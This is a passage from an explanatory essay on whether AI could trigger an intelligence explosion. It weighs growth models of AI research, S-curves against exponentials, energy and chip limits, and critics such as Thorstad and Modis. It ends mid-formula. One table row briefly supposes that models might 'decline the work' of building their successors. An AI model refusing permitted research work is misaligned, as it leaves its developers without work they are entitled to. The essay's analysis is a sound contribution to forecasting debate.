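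If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, as in Kurzweil's latest data, and the software arrives ten years after the hardware is ready, the original price of running one copy would buy enough hardware for about 180. After twenty years, it would buy enough for about 33,000. Sandberg concludes that a takeoff should be gradual if it comes early and abrupt if it comes late, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

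Two things weaken this conclusion. First, modern AI takes far more computing power to train than to run, which neither scenario accounts for. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a company with enough computing power to train a leading model can then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same hardware. Even an early takeoff could therefore start with a large overhang. Second, according to Forethought, the first AI able to do the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

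The argument also has an internal tension. If 10,000 human researchers can't do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, the same should hold for 10,000 copies of an AI. A hardware overhang makes takeoff abrupt only to the extent that extra research effort speeds up progress, or that the spare computing power makes each AI faster instead of adding copies.

### A growth model for AI research

Most of the current debate uses economists' standard measure of how much progress research effort produces. Forethought illustrates it with a toy example in which AI does all the AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps taking 1.5 times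 as many papers as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing down.

Research gets harder in both cases, but they differ in whether the work needed for each doubling grows by more or less than the workforce, which doubles.

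The general equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones (1995):

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *A*^(1−*b*) *S*^*m*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *S* is research effort and *c* is a constant. Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *c* *A*^(−*b*) *S*^*m*. With effort held fixed, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^*b*, so *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^*m*, so *m* measures how much extra effort speeds up growth. Sandberg's doubt about the 10,000 researchers amounts to saying that *m* is below 1.

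While people do the research, *S* grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as good can do twice the research on the same hardware, so *S* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *S* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(*m*−*b*). If *m* is greater than *b*, so that *r* = *m*/*b* exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and growth is hyperbolic. Growth is exponential if *r* equals 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

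Each doubling takes 2^(*b*−*m*) times as long as the one before. With *b* = 1 and *m* = 1.2, that is 0.87 times as long, and endless doublings would fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. With *m* = 0.8, each takes 15% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the totals are:

| Improvement in software | *m* = 1.2 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
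| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 billion-fold (30 doublings) | 7.6 years | 30 years | 424 years |

The columns begin close together, so someone living through the first few years would struggle to tell which one they were in. The right-hand column also grows without limit, unlike the series that stalled at 21%, but a millionfold improvement spread over a century is too slow to be an explosion.

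Whether growth explodes depends only on the ratio *r*, but its pace depends on *b* and *m* separately. An *m* above 1 would be unusual among people, who often duplicate one another's work. Setting *m* = 1 and *b* = 0.83 gives the same *r* of 1.2 but a slower explosion, which reaches its limit in about nine times the time the first doubling takes.

*r* is useful because researchers can estimate it before AI does any of the research. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When effort has long grown at a steady rate, software improves *r* times as fast as effort grows. If software doubled every eight months and effort every twelve, for example, *r* would be 1.5. The real figure is uncertain, and Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, gives a median estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

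Human population growth may once have been part of a similar loop. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas that improve technology. The equations give hyperbolic population growth, which fitted world population until about 1970. The loop weakened once richer societies stopped using extra output to raise more children. AI could restore it, because companies could add artificial researchers by copying them.

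### When AI does only part of the work

The step from *A* to *S* is also a strong assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with measurable quantities. It multiplies *r* by two elasticities. The first is the percentage by which AI's abilities rise when its algorithms become 1% more efficient, and the second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI's abilities rise by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own only if the product exceeds 1. If *r* were 1.2 but a 1% improvement in algorithms ultimately raised research effort by only 0.5%, the product would be 0.6 and progress would slow without more people or chips. The paper's rough estimate is that the product is below 1 for now but rising.

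Research effort would rise less than proportionally if something else it needs ran short, such as human judgment or computing power for experiments. An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose computing use is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing at first, even unlimited progress on one can at most halve the total. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to make more progress on tasks where it can check results easily, such as making a program run faster, than on finding a new architecture.

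They also make Chalmers's worry about correlation precise. The loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve AI, and those could accelerate while the broad abilities that matter for the rest of the economy lag behind, perhaps for lack of training data.

The feedback can run across several machines or companies. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. His version is the gain in later research productivity from a small advance, divided by the extra difficulty that the advance brings. When the number is above 1, small advances grow from one generation of AI to the next. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.7, neither would reach this threshold alone. But if advances in each also help the other with a strength of 0.4, the combined number is 1.1, so small advances would grow across the pair.

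### Why a real explosion would end

In the first column of the table, the thirtieth doubling takes less than a week and the hundredth about 35 seconds. No physical system can keep speeding up like this forever, and developers need time to train and test each new AI system. In Burtsev's model, this delay limits how fast progress can accelerate. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between generations, the effect of an extra advance grows by at most half every six months. A company can raise this limit only by shortening its development cycle, not by adding researchers or chips.

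Software on fixed hardware can also improve only so far, because a chip performs a finite number of operations per second and every task takes some minimum number of operations. As designers approach that minimum, each further doubling of efficiency gets harder, so *b* rises and *r* falls below 1, even if it started well above. More hardware would raise the limit, but making it takes energy, materials and factories.

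How reassuring this is depends on how high the ceiling is. A thousandfold improvement takes only ten doublings, and an explosion that stopped there would still be drastic. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden think it about 60% likely that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

### What evidence would bear on each assumption

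Good's "unquestionably" covers several assumptions, and different evidence bears on each.

| Assumption | Evidence in favor | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| People can build human-level AI | Systems that do most intellectual work unaided | Kinds of work on which systems stay stuck as methods and hardware improve |
| The method extends past the human level | The same training methods go on to beat the best experts | Performance stalls near the level of the people who supply the data |
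| Better AI means proportionately more research | A laboratory that switches to a better model makes faster progress with the same staff and chips | The gain shrinks because people, chips or experiments hold up the rest |
| *r* is above 1 | Software improves faster than research effort grows | Steady progress takes ever faster growth in effort |
| Gains in AI research carry over to other fields | Medicine, law or engineering improve along with programming | Progress stays in tasks with quick, automatic checks |
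| People let the process run | Companies use each model to build the next without long pauses | Governments or companies halt it, or models decline the work |

The assumption about human-level AI has the broadest support, since human brains show that matter can be arranged to think. The case for an explosion depends mostly on the assumptions about *r* and about proportionate research. Both are claims about quantities that could prove true or false, and neither follows from the meaning of "intelligence" or "design".

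A steep rise in test scores would not show whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. Burtsev points out that adding chips and staff can produce fast progress without any such feedback. A feedback loop that has just crossed the threshold for explosive growth may also look like ordinary growth. AI companies hold more direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

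## Do exponential trends last, or do they level off?

Kurzweil and his critics agree that nothing physical grows exponentially forever, but not on when the growth will slow. Kurzweil thinks the limits will matter only after the Singularity, while the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks several of the important trends are already slowing. Past data can't settle this as easily as either man's charts suggest.

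### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year. One grows exponentially, and the other two follow S-curves with different ceilings.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

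After five years the largest gap is 3%. Someone who could measure the quantity only to within 5% could not tell whether the ceiling was a thousand or a million, or whether there was one at all.

The table also shows that a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the slowdown by only ten years. A forecaster therefore needs only a rough estimate of the ceiling. Early data don't provide one, so it has to come from another source, such as physics, geology or the size of a market.

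Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculates when an exponential diverges from an S-curve. The exponential is 15% higher once the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, when the quantity still has about a sevenfold increase to come. His best example is the total amount of oil that the United States has produced. Over more than ninety years of good records, from 1859 to 1951, an exponential fitted the data about as well as an S-curve did.

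### Modis's case, and how his own forecasts did

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon after, explosive. Modis replies that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes. He is right, so nobody can date a Singularity by looking for the bend.

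Modis then offers a substitute definition of the "knee" as the moment when a growing technology starts to affect society seriously. Based on oil, transistors and world population, he puts it at between 7% and 13% of the eventual ceiling. That would leave at most a fourteenfold increase, far too little for a Singularity. But these percentages depend on each trend having a ceiling, and for transistors he assumed one by constraining his curve to level off by the late 2020s. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold from its level at the time.

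That forecast failed. Poulson, the Intel processor that Modis cited as evidence for his S-curve, had about 3 billion transistors. Apple's M1 Max of 2021 has 57 billion on a single chip, although it includes a large graphics processor. Two of his other forecasts also came out too low:

- **Internet use.** Modis thought that the share of people online had reached its ceiling at 72% in the United States and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. In both places it is now above 90%.
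- **American output.** He expected growth to slow progressively from 2013, because an S-curve fitted past output three times better than an exponential. Output instead grew by about 2.4% a year from 2013 to 2024, faster than in the ten years before.

Modis was right that growth won't necessarily continue just because it closely fits an exponential, but a close fit to an S-curve doesn't show where growth will stop. His own work on population illustrates how much the estimated ceiling can change with the period chosen. The S-curve he fitted to world population since 1900 is already flattening, while the one he fitted to the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75%.

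### What guarantees the next curve?

Kurzweil's main answer is that successive technologies, like the five he found in the history of computing, each follow an S-curve but together form an exponential trend.

Modis accepts that S-curves form chains but argues that the chain as a whole also follows an S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until there were none left to find. He also claims that the waves get shorter as the whole process nears its ceiling, so an industry that replaces its products ever faster is approaching its limit. Kurzweil takes the same faster replacement as a sign of acceleration. We can't tell from the speed of replacement which of them is right unless we already know how much growth is left.

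A successor technology is not guaranteed to arrive. Kurzweil (2006) acknowledged this in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, writing that anyone who extends an exponential trend must check that the technologies to support it are available and will not saturate. The claim that a chain of technologies will sustain exponential growth therefore needs evidence about each of them.

A new S-curve does sometimes follow an old one, but only after decades. Annual American oil production fell for most of the period from 1970 to 2008, as Modis's S-curve implied it should, and then hydraulic fracturing more than doubled it.

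In other cases no successor has appeared. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Concorde flew faster, but airlines retired it in 2003. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking by leaving out the many technologies that have broken his law. One trend he did include, the number of steps a microprocessor takes per second (its clock speed), stalled at about the time his book appeared. Clock speed rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004, from 740 thousand steps per second to 3.8 billion, but didn't double in the next twenty years.

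Chipmakers kept raising total performance by putting more processors side by side, so exponential growth continued for calculations per dollar but not for the speed of each processor. Programs that can divide their work among many processors, such as those that train AI systems, benefited far more than programs that must run one step at a time. A forecaster who predicts continued exponential growth in "computing" has to say which measure the forecast depends on.

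### The chart of historical milestones

Kurzweil supports the wider claim that change itself is accelerating with a chart he calls "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to happen. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a sloping straight line.

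A list of 28 milestones that Modis compiled and Kurzweil also charted helps show what the line means. The later milestones, dated in years before 2000, are the wheel and writing (4,907), democracy (2,437), the number zero (1,440), the Renaissance (539), the industrial revolution (223), modern physics (100), the structure of DNA (50) and the Internet (5). Most are very roughly half as far from 2000 as the one before. If that pattern continued, infinitely many milestones would fit in before the year 2000.

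In the Washington Monthly post *the singularity*, Kevin Drum (2005) extended Kurzweil's line to the present and found that the Singularity should be "right on our doorstep, not 40 years away". Kevin Kelly developed the point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, where he argued that somebody who drew the same chart in 1800 would have concluded that the Singularity was due that year.

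Modis's list supports his argument. Measured from 1800, the same milestones lie about 4,700, 2,240, 1,240, 340 and 23 years back, and they crowd toward 1800 just as the full list crowds toward 2000. The date at which the trend appears to reach infinity therefore depends on which year the person drawing the chart chooses as year zero.

Kelly goes too far, though, when he says that any chart with two logarithmic axes will point to the present. Evenly spaced events would give a horizontal line, because the wait for the next event would always be the same. The sloping line shows that the listed events come closer together toward the present, but not whether history sped up or whether people remember and list more of what happened recently, a possibility that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has raised.

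*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats the milestones as points on a hyperbola. An analyst can then estimate from the data the date when the curve reaches infinity, instead of fixing it at the present. But the older milestones hardly affect the estimate, because moving the date by 45 years changes the age of agriculture by about 0.2%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which events of the last few centuries are included.

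Kurzweil replied to Drum and Kelly that the line on the "Countdown" chart cannot be extended, because extending a straight line is valid only when time runs along an ordinary axis. He said the chart's only purpose is to show that change has accelerated. This answers Kelly's objection, but it also means that the chart does not support 2045 or any other date for the Singularity.

The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events. Many of the earlier ones are branchings on the line that led to people, such as the first primates, the first hominids and the genus *Homo*. A biologist could list similar branchings for cows over billions of years of evolution, and that list would not lead to computers.

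Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a chart of fifteen lists of milestones, by authors including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The chart is sometimes presented as his answer to Myers, but the book came out before Myers or Kelly wrote. The chart shows that Kurzweil didn't invent the pattern by picking events himself. But the lists are not independent. Two of them are by Modis, who built his milestones from thirteen sources, and one of those sources, the biochemist Paul Boyer, also appears in the chart under his own name. The authors may also share a bias, because they all wrote in recent times and were all interested in how humans came about.

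### Counting the missing milestones

The milestones can at least be tested on events since the list was made. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, fitted two curves to the 28 milestones, on the assumption that all of them were equally important. The curves match the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest point. They give very different dates for what comes next:

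| Milestone | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis looked for five new milestones between 2009 and 2021 and found none on the scale of the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concluded that change is at its peak and will soon slow down.

Kurzweil could object that he doesn't believe in the kind of exponential Modis describes. Modis counts in milestones rather than years. In his fit, each wait between milestones is less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would occur before 2022. Kurzweil calls extending the line in this way invalid.

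Modis's list of milestones is still evidence against one of Kurzweil's own claims. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, that the world would match the whole twentieth century's progress by 2014, and that it would do so again in the following seven years. Modis lists three milestones in the twentieth century, dated around 1900, 1950 and 1995. If Kurzweil were right, there should have been about six more by 2021. Even counting smartphones, gene editing and deep learning, it would be hard to argue that the world had made twice the progress of the century that brought electrification, flight, antibiotics and computers.

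The weakness of the test is that Modis judges his own forecasts, and people often recognize a milestone only long afterwards. He suggests that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology could count as the milestone of 2033. If AI already counted as that milestone by 2026, it came much later than the exponential fit predicted and several years earlier than the S-curve predicted.

### The population that was due to become infinite

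World population offers a better test, because people can count it. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960), in the *Science* article *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to estimates covering about two thousand years:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The formula gives almost exactly hyperbolic growth, with the population becoming infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, which the authors gave as Friday, 13 November 2026. They justified the formula by arguing that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming whatever limits its growth.

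The formula did well for a while. It gave 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3.0 billion, and the actual population exceeded its figures until the mid-1990s. For 2000 it gave 6.9 billion, but there were 6.1 billion. For the start of 2025 it gave 96 billion, almost twelve times the actual population.

The growth rate had departed from the formula earlier. The formula requires the rate to keep rising, to 3.7% a year by 2000, but the real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Growth slowed without reaching a physical limit, and Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have more children.

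Von Foerster's formula failed even though two thousand years of data and a plausible mechanism supported it, so a curve's long fit to past data doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue.

### Is economic growth hyperbolic or a series of steps?

Growth in world output has also sped up over the very long run, and this trend is still debated. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes history as a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed and every 15 years after the industrial revolution.

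The shift to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the shift to industry made it 60 times faster. Hanson calculates that if another shift sped up growth by similar factors, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Each earlier mode of growth ended after output had grown by a factor of a few hundred, so he tentatively suggests that the next might begin within a century. He has only two transitions to work from, so his estimates of speed and timing are closer to analogies than to measurements.

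Other researchers fit one smooth hyperbola to the same history. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman added random shocks to such a curve and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He took the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objected that estimates of output before the modern era are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration. He argued that a single jump at the industrial revolution explains much of the pattern.

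If growth followed a smooth hyperbola, it should have kept speeding up within the industrial era, whereas Hanson's modes imply that it should have stayed fairly steady until something new began. World economic growth has in fact slowed, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3%. This counts against the smooth hyperbola, but it doesn't rule out a new mode, because Hanson's earlier modes began with little warning.

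### Heat and the minimum energy of computing

A curve fitted to past growth can't show where that growth will level off, so it is better to examine what could stop computing from growing and how far away each obstacle is.

Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. The power a chip's switching circuits use is roughly proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is the electrical charge they hold per volt, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. For decades, as engineers made transistors smaller, they could also lower the voltage, which let them raise the clock speed without making the chip hotter. Around 2005 they could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off, so any large increase in clock speed would have overheated the chip.

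A more basic limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation, roughly 250 million times as much. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the gap is about 250,000-fold, or 18 doublings of efficiency.

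Ordinary silicon chips will stop improving well before that, because they also lose energy in their wires and through leakage. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) estimated that these chips could become only about 200 times more efficient than they were at the time, which is fewer than eight doublings.

These limits are a serious problem for Kurzweil's 2045 calculation, in which $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, the machine would need at least 290 kilowatts, about as much as 240 American homes use. The 10³⁵ calculations per second that he expected from a year's production of computers would take about fifteen times as much energy as humanity now uses.

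A reversible computer, which Kurzweil discusses in his book, could in principle use less energy per step than Landauer's limit allows, because it avoids erasing information. Nobody has built one at a useful scale, so his forecast for 2045 depends on a new kind of computer as well as a continued fall in price.

### Chips, electricity and money

The limits that AI companies face soonest are industrial, such as the supply of electricity and chips. The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown about fourfold a year, much faster than chips have improved, because companies have bought more chips and run them for longer. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that by 2030 the supply of electricity would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations and the supply of chips about 9 × 10²⁹. The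 largest runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶.

Both shortages were already visible in 2025. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said late that year that the company could have chips in stock with no powered buildings to plug them into. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory that AI chips need, said in October that it had sold its whole output for 2026. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimates that data centers used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Electricity is scarce mainly where companies want it, and new grid connections and power stations take years to build.

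Money could run short next. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that pace, a single run would cost 1% of the world's annual output by about 2035. Investors would pay that only if they expected AI to earn it back.

| Limit | Starting point | Room for growth | Doublings |
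|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of ordinary silicon chips | Chips of 2023 | 200-fold | 8 |
| Electricity for one training run by 2030 | Largest runs of 2025 | 400-fold | 9 |
| 1% of world output spent on one run | $1 billion run | 1,100-fold | 10 |
| Chips for one training run by 2030 | Largest runs of 2025 | 1,800-fold | 11 |
| Landauer's limit, at 1,000 erased bits per operation | H100 chip | 250,000-fold | 18 |

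If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach the limit set by the electricity supply in a little over four years, around the end of the decade. After that, companies could enlarge them only as fast as they could add power stations and chip factories or make their chips more efficient. The growth in computing for AI is therefore likely to slow long before it reaches any limit set by physics. Whether progress in AI also slows depends on how much researchers can still gain from better algorithms.

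## Does each further advance become harder to make?

If companies can no longer enlarge their training runs fourfold a year, progress in AI will depend mainly on how fast researchers find better algorithms. Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves expected that search to slow. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article in MIT Technology Review, they argued that a "complexity brake" would keep the Singularity from arriving by 2045.

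### The complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

The brake, as Allen and Greaves described it, is that scientists who go deeper into a natural system need more and more specialized knowledge and have to keep making their theories more complicated. *Existential risk from AI*, a page mapping their argument, reproduces the passage. Their main example was the brain, and they wrote that the closer researchers look at it, the more variation they find (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

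AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument. Programmers could get the software for human-level AI by understanding the brain, copying a brain, or inventing something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long. They argued that even with a good scan, somebody copying a brain would have to know how each part behaves, and that AI research did not seem to be improving exponentially. AI Impacts concluded that their article offers too little evidence to settle the question. Slow progress doesn't imply any particular date unless somebody measures both the rate of progress and how much work remains.

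Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. Allen and Greaves had written, in a passage reprinted in *The Complexity Brake*, that evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas the transistors in a computer are identical. Kurzweil answered with his book's argument that the genome is too short to specify so many separate designs.

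This undermines the claim that every part of the brain has its own design. But neither side measured how fast people are coming to understand the brain, so neither established a date.

AI researchers have since avoided the brake largely by building systems without understanding the brain. The brake still applies to uploading, and the genome argument does little to counter it there, because a person's memories come from experience.

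### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produce it:

research productivity = (d*A*/d*t* ÷ *A*) / *S*

Here *A* is what researchers improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and *S* is the number of researchers. Many economists' growth models assume that this ratio is constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers sustain exponential growth forever.

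The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. At 2014 productivity, as many researchers as in the early 1970s would have increased the number of transistors by only about 2% a year.

The finding depends on counting progress in percentages. By Thorstad's figures, doubling the number of transistors on the best chips meant adding 3,500 in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Chip researchers of the 2010s added far more transistors per person than their predecessors. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

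They also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85% of the companies in their sample. It has also fallen 41-fold for the United States economy as a whole since the 1930s, because research effort has grown 23-fold while productivity growth has slowed. This is evidence against a reply an optimist could make, that research productivity holds steady across the economy because people keep opening new fields as old ones decline, as when electricity followed steam. According to Nintil, a blog on science and economics, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found declines outside the United States too.

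Skeptics about an intelligence explosion cite this work because it suggests that AI research will also need ever more effort. Supporters also cite it, arguing that AI could supply that effort. The number of chip researchers grew by a factor of 18 over four decades, limited by how fast universities could train them and whether companies could pay them. A company with a program that could do the research could copy it within hours, if it had enough chips to run the copies.

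The figures for chips also show that ideas can get much harder to find while *r*, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, stays far above 1. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so *r* was roughly 5. Doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of chip researchers, so chips didn't improve explosively.

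This value may not apply to AI software, and it leaves out chipmakers' growing spending on factories. But it does show that the growing difficulty of finding ideas isn't enough to rule out an explosion. The difficulty would also have to grow faster than the research force.

### Thorstad's other objections

Thorstad doubts an explosion partly because new ideas become harder to find, but he also gives several other reasons. He starts with how much growth an explosion would require. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks this is so unlike ordinary growth that forecasting it requires very strong evidence, though he doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

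**Harder ideas.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, leaving those that are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research, but in the 2000s for less than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of improvement becomes large over many rounds.

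Thorstad is right that the losses compound, but in an explosion the workforce does too. Commenters on Riley Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper made this objection. One pointed to work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in which economic growth becomes hyperbolic despite strongly diminishing returns, provided AI can replace most human labor. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive. He lists them as one reason for doubt and asks supporters for an argument strong enough to overcome it.

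**Limited resources.** Thorstad points out that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide. He accepts that engineers may get around these limits, but expects growth to slow while they look for ways to do so. Supporters of a software explosion already assume a fixed stock of chips, so for them these limits mostly affect how far the explosion could go.

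**Performance has lagged behind hardware.** Transistor counts rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a 33-million-fold increase, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

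This is a good objection to treating computing power as a measure of intelligence, as Kurzweil does when he speaks of a billionfold expansion by 2045. It is less clear as evidence about an intelligence explosion, partly because of the scales used. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a rating that rises in a straight line means odds that grow exponentially. The other three fields use different measures, so the Elo scale doesn't explain their results.

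An AI company can also use better software to run more copies of its AI instead of making each copy smarter, though how useful the extra copies are is a separate question.

Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis by pointing to what Turing designed. Thorstad finds this argument too weak. He replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater ability to design machines.

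According to Harris's summary, Bostrom claimed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If so, any increase in effort would make capacity grow even faster. But data from Bloom and colleagues contradict his claim, because they show that the effort rose 18-fold.

Bostrom also suggested that the first emulation of a human brain would improve quickly, because programmers could leave out unneeded neural detail to make it run faster, or emulate other people to get a wider range of skills. Thorstad accepts that the first gains might come fast, but sees no reason to think they would last long enough to produce a superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns fairly soon.

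Another commenter asked what evidence would satisfy Thorstad, short of an explosion already under way. A reliable measurement of *r* well above 1 for AI software would answer his point that ideas become harder to find, but not his point about bottlenecks.

### One slow step can hold up the rest

Thorstad takes his bottleneck argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. For 90 of them researchers think and write code, and for 10 they wait while chips train an experimental model. If AI does the 90 days of work instantly, the project still takes 10 days. That is ten times faster, but no further improvement in the AI can shorten it.

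If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the work as a whole goes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

| AI speeds up its share of the work by | Whole project, if that share is 90% | Whole project, if that share is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times faster | 9.2 times faster |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 91 |
| No limit | 10 | 100 |

A tenfold speedup would still be drastic, since it would fit ten years of research into one. But it would happen only once, so for an explosion, AI would have to keep shrinking the slow part of research as well.

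Several commenters on Harris's summary thought that progress could continue despite bottlenecks. One argued that intelligent problem solvers find ways round them, and that if bottlenecks were as serious as Thorstad suggests, nobody would have built programs that beat every human at chess and Go. Another gave examples from AI research. A company short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. A company stuck on algorithms can train a larger model.

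In the 100-day project, researchers might likewise spend more time thinking so that they can run fewer or smaller experiments. The formula leaves this out because it treats the 10 days of computing as always necessary. Two economists have tried to find out from data whether AI researchers can replace some computing with thinking.

### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research effort *F* as something that companies make from computing power *K* and labor *L*:

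*F* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

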